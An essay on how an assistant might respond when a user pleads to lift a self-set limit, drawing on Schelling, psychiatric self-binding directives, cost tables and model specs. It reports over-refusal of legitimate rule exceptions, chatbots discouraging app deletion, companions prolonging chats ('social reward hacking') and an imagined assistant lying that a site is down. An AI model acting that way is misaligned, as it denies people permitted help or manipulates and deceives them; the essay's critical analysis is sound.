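Separate software can track the time and count the overrides, but an assistant's developers still have to decide how it should respond when a user who set a limit on Sunday pleads to lift it on Tuesday. The user has as much right to decide on Tuesday as they had on Sunday. They may only be tired and tempted, but they may also have learned something since, for instance that the limit is making them miserable. An assistant that always gives way makes the limit useless on the evenings when the user needs it, but one that never gives way overrules an adult about how to spend their own time.

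### Whose side a helper should take

In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), the economist Thomas Schelling imagines that someone asks us to promise to frustrate their later wishes. We agree, and they then release us from the promise. He asks whether we must still keep it, or are even allowed to.

Schelling separates this from ordinary changes of mood, where people plan to satisfy their later wishes. Someone who expects to want a film tonight normally makes sure their hotel room has a television. Schelling describes asking for a room without one because he knows he will want to watch, and he plans to defeat that wish. Shefrin and Thaler's model has a planner above the doers, so an enforcer could obey the planner. Schelling finds no such planner in these cases, only selves who take turns in charge and have strong views about what happens during each other's turn.

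Schelling's main example comes from a film of *Moby Dick*. Three sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the ship's blacksmith burns the stump of his leg to close the wound. Ahab clearly begs them not to, and he knows the medical consequences. Schelling first thought this an easy case, because in Ahab's place he would thank the sailors afterwards. Then he began to doubt what the thanks would prove, since the man who gives them is no longer the man in pain. An observer who isn't in pain isn't impartial either. Schelling concludes that he can't weigh an hour of agony against a life within one person any better than he could between two people, so he is taking sides when he favors the Ahab who wants to live.

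This is awkward for an assistant that checks its decisions by asking the next morning whether the person is glad it refused. The answer is useful evidence, but it comes from the person's morning self, who didn't have to go without the videos. If the assistant treats a change of mind as considered only when the person endorses it after the temptation has passed, it lets that calmer self decide.

The calmer self can also be careless about discomfort it doesn't feel. In *The intimate contest for self-command*, Schelling (1980) recalls that as a boy he tried to toughen himself for Antarctic exploration by going to bed with one blanket too few. He made that decision while warm, then woke up cold in the night, cursed his earlier self and resolved to put the blanket back. The next evening, warm again, he left it off. Someone who bans all weekday videos after a restful Sunday may likewise be overlooking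 how tired they will feel during the week.

Many cases are still easy. Few people would hesitate to refuse a drunk friend who asks for the car keys. Schelling thinks we discount what people want when they are half asleep, overexcited or captured by something such as television. The last of these fits Tuesday evening well. He adds that a simple interruption sometimes frees them, but that at other times they scheme like addicts to get back to it.

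In the harder cases, he suspects that looking for the authentic self is a mistake, because both selves can be authentic. A helper then has to deal fairly with two people with opposite needs. He compares this to the problem of a helper who believes only one self is authentic but can't tell which, and so must weigh how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do.

### Four rules an assistant could follow

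The simplest rule is for the assistant to follow the latest instruction. Someone who pleads on Tuesday to drop a limit they set on Sunday has to live through the evening, and they know everything they knew on Sunday plus whatever has happened since. The rule also protects people whose limits weren't entirely their own idea. Schelling gives most weight to the objection that employers, judges or spouses might start to demand binding commitments, and a controlling partner gains little from a limit that the other person can drop on the spot.

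American law, as he described it in 1982, mostly worked this way. Guests at a weight-loss resort could agree to pay only if the resort kept them there, but it couldn't hold them once they asked to leave. A promise to oneself had no legal force either, since whoever receives a promise can release the person who made it.

But Sunday's request was a free choice too. Schelling points out that the law lets people bind themselves to others by contract, because being able to make a firm promise is a useful freedom, but it offers very little to someone who wants to bind themselves for their own good. An assistant that always follows the latest message offers that person just as little, however clearly they asked for help.

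The opposite rule is to follow the earlier instruction, within the bounds the person agreed at the time. Jon Elster, whose book *Ulysses and the Sirens* deals with people who bind themselves in advance, gave a reason for favouring the earlier self. According to Schelling, Elster proposed deciding which self is authentic on the basis that one typically plans ahead and arranges to restrain the other, while the other, once in command, thinks only about the current episode. The person who gave the instruction on Sunday was thinking ahead to Tuesday evening, when they probably won't be thinking about the rest of the week.

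But planning ahead doesn't make someone right. Schelling warns that the wrong self might act first, as if Mr Hyde could legally oblige Dr Jekyll to keep the drink that turns him into Hyde. Facts can also change. Schelling imagines someone who arranges to forfeit money if anyone sees them smoking, then learns that they are terminally ill or not susceptible to the hazards of tobacco. The limit would then have no purpose, and enforcing it would be cruel.

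His example suggests reconsidering a limit when the reason for doing so would have surprised the person who set it. Someone who bans videos on weekday evenings expects to be tired and bored on some of them, so tiredness on Tuesday is no reason to reconsider. They probably didn't expect a lecturer to post exam material on the site, so that could be a reason. The test is harder to apply to "I didn't know it would feel this bad", because the person may have known when they set the limit, or may have forgotten, as the runner Rachel had when she signed her contract.

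An assistant could instead judge each reason on its merits. This is the only one of the four rules that allows for a good reason nobody foresaw. Schelling imagines something similar for contracts that would let others lock a person up until they sobered up or lost weight. Somebody would have to find out what the person was screaming about. If the person only wanted cigarettes or more food, the contract would stand.

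The main objection to the rule is that the assistant often can't check what the person says. People who explain themselves well would get more evenings off from their limits than people who don't, whether or not their reasons were better. The rule also has a company's software decide whether an adult is making good use of an evening, which few people have in mind when they ask for help with a video habit.

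The remaining possibility is for the person to decide beforehand how the assistant should handle pleas. An old example is the passage of the *Odyssey* that Schelling quotes at the start of his 1980 essay, in which Odysseus is told to have his crew tie him to the mast and add more ropes if he begs them to free him. Because the plan already covers his begging, the crew don't have to decide whether he means it.

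On Sunday, the person could write something milder: "If I ask after six, remind me once why I set this. If I still want to watch, open one video. If I want to end the limit, make me wait until noon the next day." The assistant then has much less to judge, and on Tuesday the person is treated the way they chose. But they still chose these terms on Sunday, without knowing what Tuesday would be like. Most people also won't bother to write any terms unless the assistant asks for them when the limit is set.

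Regular reviews would give the later self a say in the terms of the limit. In a footnote, Schelling imagines each self hiring a lawyer, so that the two could strike a bargain without being present together. An assistant could do a modest version of this by saving the reasons a person gives for a limit on Sunday and their complaints about it on Tuesday, then showing them both at another time, such as Saturday morning.

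### When patients ask doctors to overrule them

Some psychiatric patients already make similar arrangements, with far more at stake. In a self-binding directive, sometimes called a Ulysses contract, a person who is well instructs clinicians to treat them during a future severe episode even if they refuse treatment at the time. Mental health laws in parts of Europe, North America and Australasia now provide for these directives.

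Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, studied what patients think of these directives. People with bipolar disorder have episodes of mania or depression and typically recover their judgement in between. In late 2017, 932 people with the diagnosis completed an online survey sent out by the charity Bipolar UK. Asked whether it was a good idea for a person's care plan to apply even if they no longer agreed with it during an episode, 77% said definitely or probably yes, and 10% said definitely or probably no. The researchers also analysed the reasons that 565 respondents gave in their own words.

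| View of self-binding directives | People | Most common reasons |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 463 (82%) | Illness distorts their thinking (89%) |
| Undecided | 37 (7%) | Practical worries about writing or using a directive (97%) |
| Against | 65 (12%) | Practical worries (51%); their thinking when ill is still valid (40%); harm to rights or self-respect (40%) |

Supporters wrote much more about distorted thinking than about practical benefits such as safety, which only 13% mentioned. Some felt that a directive gave them more control. One supporter, who gives staff permission to detain them in hospital if necessary, wrote, "It gives back the power to me."

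Some opponents, by contrast, saw a directive as a threat to their freedom. One enjoyed being manic, got a lot done in that state, and expected a psychiatrist to press for a directive that covered it. Another had a controlling family and feared what might happen. A third argued that holding people to a plan they made for a hypothetical situation would breach their rights once the situation was real. The same reasoning supports following a user's latest instruction, though these people had much more to lose than someone who might spend an evening watching videos.

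Other opponents wanted doctors to have more discretion. One trusted clinicians to treat the symptoms in front of them rather than follow "some guess made the previous year". This is the argument for judging each case on its merits. Several people worried that they would change their minds while well and forget to update the document. An assistant can easily reduce that risk by giving every limit an end date and asking the person to renew it.

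The survey has several weaknesses. Only 5.6% of the mailing list completed either it or a parallel survey for carers, and the question began by telling people that some think self-binding statements are a good idea. Most respondents were presumably well when they answered, so the survey gathered few answers from people in the state in which a directive would overrule them. Schelling admits to a similar bias, noting that he writes only when he is awake and so does not represent the self that would rather stay in bed.

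Even so, many of the supporters knew what compulsion was like. About 36% had experience of formal detention, compared with 25% of opponents. An earlier analysis of the same survey, *Why have I not been told about this?*, found that interest in self-binding was associated with past compulsory treatment and with trust in mental health services. If the same is true of software, people will let an assistant hold out against them only when they trust the company behind it.

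The 82% doesn't apply directly to a limit on videos. Most of the people who explained their views, for or against, seemed to assume that a directive would take effect only once illness had clearly impaired the person's ability to decide. Some scholars have proposed directives that apply even if the patient can still decide, which Gergel and colleagues call the most controversial version. An assistant that holds a bored but clear-headed adult to the rule they set on Sunday is doing something closer to that version, though it is more acceptable because the stakes are lower and the person can still leave.

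The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities has called for an end to involuntary treatment, even where illness impairs judgement, though it also supports people's right to plan ahead.

A gambler on a losing streak, or a drunk person, falls somewhere between the patient and the bored viewer. The directives are a useful model for these cases because in a good one, the person describes a state they know from experience and will recognise again. "Hold out if I've already lost £50 tonight" is a better instruction than "never listen to me" because the person specifies when they expect their judgement to fail.

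### What each mistake costs

Suppose a person asks to end a limit, and there is a 50% chance that they have thought it through. Assume that, of Schelling's two errors, wrongly granting the request does 10 units of harm and wrongly refusing it does 20. Assume also that a delay does 2 units of harm when the request is genuine and stops 60% of impulsive requests. With a delay, an impulsive request then does 0.4 × 10 = 4 units of harm on average.

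| Answer | Cost if the change is considered | Cost if it is impulsive | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant at once | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Refuse | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Delay | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Delay is the cheapest answer here. To see how far this depends on the 50%, let p be the chance that the change is considered. The average costs are then:

grant = (1 − p) × 10

refuse = p × 20

delay = p × 2 + (1 − p) × 4

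Delay remains the best option as long as p is between about 18% and 75%. Below that range the assistant should refuse, and above it the assistant should grant the request at once. A rough estimate of p is therefore enough, and the assistant will rarely have a precise one. Changing the other inputs can also reverse the order of the options, as the next table shows by varying them one at a time.

| What changes | Grant | Refuse | Delay | Cheapest |
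|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 10 | 3 | Delay |
| 80% of requests are considered | 2 | 16 | 2.4 | Grant |
| 10% of requests are considered | 9 | 2 | 3.8 | Refuse |
| The delay stops only 10% of impulsive requests | 5 | 10 | 5.5 | Grant |
| The delay costs a genuine request 20 | 5 | 10 | 12 | Grant |
| Wrongly granting costs 200 | 100 | 10 | 41 | Refuse |

The row where delaying a genuine request does a harm of 20 represents a student whose exam is tomorrow, for whom waiting is as bad as a refusal. The last row represents the gambler who could lose their savings. With the other inputs unchanged, refusing becomes the least harmful answer once the harm from wrongly granting a request exceeds 45.

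When only a single evening of videos is at stake, giving way is quite often the better choice. In the running example, a bored evening does 2 units of net harm and missing a vital lecture loses 5. If the need can't wait, the assistant can only grant or refuse the request, and granting does less harm on average whenever the chance of a real need is above 2/7, or about 29%. For someone who has pleaded ten times and regretted nine of the evenings, the chance is well below that. Without such a record, an assistant would have little reason to refuse.

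The calculation also shows how much asking for a reason helps. Suppose 90% of people who have thought through their change of mind give a convincing answer, and so do 40% of people acting on impulse. The assistant then does best to delay the requests with convincing answers and refuse the others. This lowers the average loss from 3 to 2.7, a small gain for an extra conversation. If people learn what to say and 80% of the impulsive ones become convincing, the assistant does best to delay every request, and asking for a reason doesn't reduce the loss.

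These figures leave out the unpleasantness of being overruled, which people feel even when the refusal is right. If that adds 3 units of harm each time, refusing is the least harmful answer only when p is below about 5%, instead of 18%. Someone also has to choose the figures. Schelling observes that the helper, not either self, cares about the selves' combined welfare, so an assistant that picks its own figures is taking sides without saying so. It would do better to ask the person, at a calm moment, how bad a lapse would be and how bad it would be to miss something they needed.

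### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are long public documents describing how each company wants its models to behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that its content directly shapes Claude's behaviour through training. Guidance in such documents on conflicting instructions therefore affects how a model treats a limit that a user has set for themselves.

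*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, describes an order of priority for instructions. OpenAI's rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, then default guidelines. When instructions at the same level conflict, explicit ones override implicit ones. If that doesn't settle the conflict, later ones override earlier ones.

Under that order, "Drop the limit and open the site" would override Sunday's rule, because both are explicit and the plea is later. "Open the site" alone might not, since it only implies that the person wants an exception. People could also strengthen a limit by using an app whose developer includes it in the app's instructions, which outrank anything the user types on Tuesday.

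The commentary says the order makes sense if models follow the spirit of a rule. The spirit of a self-set limit is surely that a later message shouldn't override the limit just because it is later. But OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the Spec has evolved substantially since its first version in 2024, so the tie-break between earlier and later instructions may have changed.

Anthropic's constitution discusses how Claude should balance being helpful to Anthropic, to companies that build on its models and to users. Anthropic also gives Claude heuristics for weighing helpfulness against other values. Advice on balancing different parties can't by itself resolve a conflict between two messages from the same user, so much depends on Claude's judgement of what being helpful means at the time.

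OpenAI says it published its document partly because people need to understand why an AI system treats them as it does, so that they can question it. That reason applies strongly to limits people set for themselves. Someone who sets one should be able to find out in advance how the assistant will respond when they plead with it to lift the limit.

### When a model defends any rule

Developers who want an assistant to hold out more firmly might train it to refuse more often. This risks teaching it to defend rules whether or not they make sense. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) found in *Blind Refusal* that language models already do this with rules that other people impose.

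The researchers used a language model to write 1,290 requests for help getting round a rule, and sent each one to 18 model versions from seven families. In some cases the rule was fair and the user had no good reason to break it. In the rest, the authority had no right to impose the rule, its content was absurd, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. They kept only cases in which a reasonable person would see the problem at once.

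Across 19,430 replies to requests about undermined rules, the models declined to help 75.4% of the time. Some of these rules were hard to get round without dangerous knowledge, such as how to break into a computer system, but the models still declined 59.6% of the requests that involved no such knowledge. Many refusals were polite. Pattison and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it offered sympathy and alternatives but left the user unable to do what they had asked about.

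The cases most relevant to self-set limits are those where the rule is valid but there is a good reason for an exception, such as urgency. Models were least helpful in these cases, giving usable help only 22.7% of the time. They often seemed to recognize the problem but refused anyway. More than half of the refusals discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed, although human checks suggested that the grading model had overcounted these.

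The researchers didn't test limits that people set for themselves, and it would be wrong to expect the same refusal rate when the rule is the user's own rather than a landlord's. In Wei and colleagues' workplace chats, models usually dropped a task quickly when the person who had asked for it cancelled. So the same model might refuse to help someone get round a landlord's unfair rule but drop a user's own limit at the first request, which is close to the opposite of what most people would want.

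Making models more lenient in general doesn't solve this. Grok 4 helped with 58% of requests about undermined rules, the most of any model, but it also helped with 33.5% of requests to evade fair ones, compared with an average of 4.2%. To test self-set limits, a developer would need pairs of similarly worded pleas, one from someone who has carefully reconsidered the limit and one from someone acting on impulse. If the developer tested only the impulsive plea, an assistant that refused both would seem to do well.

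### An assistant that argues back

An assistant can try to talk the person out of the plea instead of refusing it. This seems more respectful, since the final choice is still theirs. But it gives the company's model a chance to change what the person wants, and the person may not notice how much it influenced them.

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, ask whether an AI system should satisfy its user's immediate preferences or challenge them for the user's long-term benefit. They suggest that a system could challenge users by deliberately making its help harder to get, as a hints-only tutor does, so that they don't lose their own skills. If the user wants, it could also use rational persuasion, meaning relevant information and sound argument.

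Kirk and colleagues worry about influence that goes beyond argument. People are more likely to take advice from someone they feel close to, and an assistant that remembers months of conversations may come to feel close. Research on the political persuasiveness of AI has mostly tested single exchanges, they point out, so it may underestimate how persuasive a system can be in a long relationship. An assistant that enforces someone's limits also learns which reminders of family, health or failure have worked on that person before.

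Even a neutral question can affect what people say they want. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people often form a preference while answering a question, so the wording changes the answer. "Do you want to break your promise to yourself?" and "Do you want to take the evening off?" are about the same videos, but would probably get different replies.

Persuasion can also produce a wrong refusal that nobody notices. If the assistant talks someone out of a considered change, they withdraw the request, and in the record it looks as if they overcame a temptation. Suppose the assistant always argues back, then grants any request the person still makes. Using the costs in the first example, if arguing stops 60% of impulsive requests, the same as the delay, but also 30% of considered ones, the average cost is 0.5 × 0.3 × 20 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 10 = 5, no better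 than granting everything at once. Arguing beats the delay only if it stops fewer than 10% of considered requests.

An advantage of a delay is that the assistant doesn't have to argue with anyone. If it does argue, it should rely mainly on what the person wrote on Sunday and on their own record. It should make the point only once, because repeated arguments put pressure on everyone who pleads, including the people who are right.

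The company may also benefit when a user breaks a limit. Someone might limit the time they spend talking to an AI companion, and then plead with the companion for more. Kirk and colleagues call it "social reward hacking" when a system uses social cues to get longer conversations or better ratings at the expense of the user's well-being. A companion that has learned to prolong conversations would tend to agree to the request, so software outside the companion should enforce this kind of limit.

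### From a reminder to a refusal

An assistant can respond to a plea in four steps, each firmer than the one before:

1. Remind the person of the limit and their reason for it, and ask if they still want to go ahead.
2. Ask what has changed since they set it.
3. Start a delay.
4. Refuse until the limit ends.

The first two steps don't need advance permission, because the person can answer in a few seconds and carry on. A delay or a refusal takes away their choice for a while, so the assistant should use one only if the person agreed to it when they set the limit. If Sunday's message was only "Keep me off the site on weekday evenings", the assistant should remind them on Tuesday, perhaps ask one question, and then do as they say. It could also offer firmer terms for Wednesday.

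When someone has agreed to firmer steps, the assistant should delay only requests to change the limit itself, and refuse only for things like gambling. Any refusal should have a fixed end date. For a single evening of videos, a reminder and a question are usually enough.

Some methods, such as lying, should be ruled out however firm the terms are. Schelling imagines a patient who can't have anaesthetic and has signed a request for surgeons to ignore any later pleas. Schelling can easily picture the surgeon telling the patient that the operation requires confining his head so that he can't speak, whether or not it does. An assistant could do something similar by claiming that the video site is down. But the person agreed only to be refused, and once they discover the lie, they have reason to doubt everything else the assistant tells them.

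The assistant also shouldn't shame the person. A record of four exceptions this month may embarrass them, but it is accurate and they asked for it. Telling them they are weak adds nothing they can use. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people stop trying when they lose confidence in their own willpower, so an assistant that attacks their confidence may bring on the next lapse.

The assistant must also never block help in an emergency. If wrongly refusing a request would do 1,000 times as much harm as wrongly granting it, granting it does less expected harm whenever the chance of a real emergency is above about 0.1%. If someone says they have chest pains and need their phone, the assistant should let them use it without asking about the goals they set. They might be lying so they can watch a video, but letting them watch it would do little harm.

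Finally, the assistant shouldn't hide how to remove the limit. Kirk and colleagues cite reports that Replika chatbots tried to dissuade users from deleting the app. An assistant that blocks sites could do the same with better intentions, by changing the subject whenever someone asked where the setting was. One opponent in Gergel and colleagues' survey was daunted by the thought of being "committed to it forever". If the person asks on Tuesday how to end the limit, the assistant should tell them which setting to use and when the change will take effect, even while it keeps the site closed for the night.
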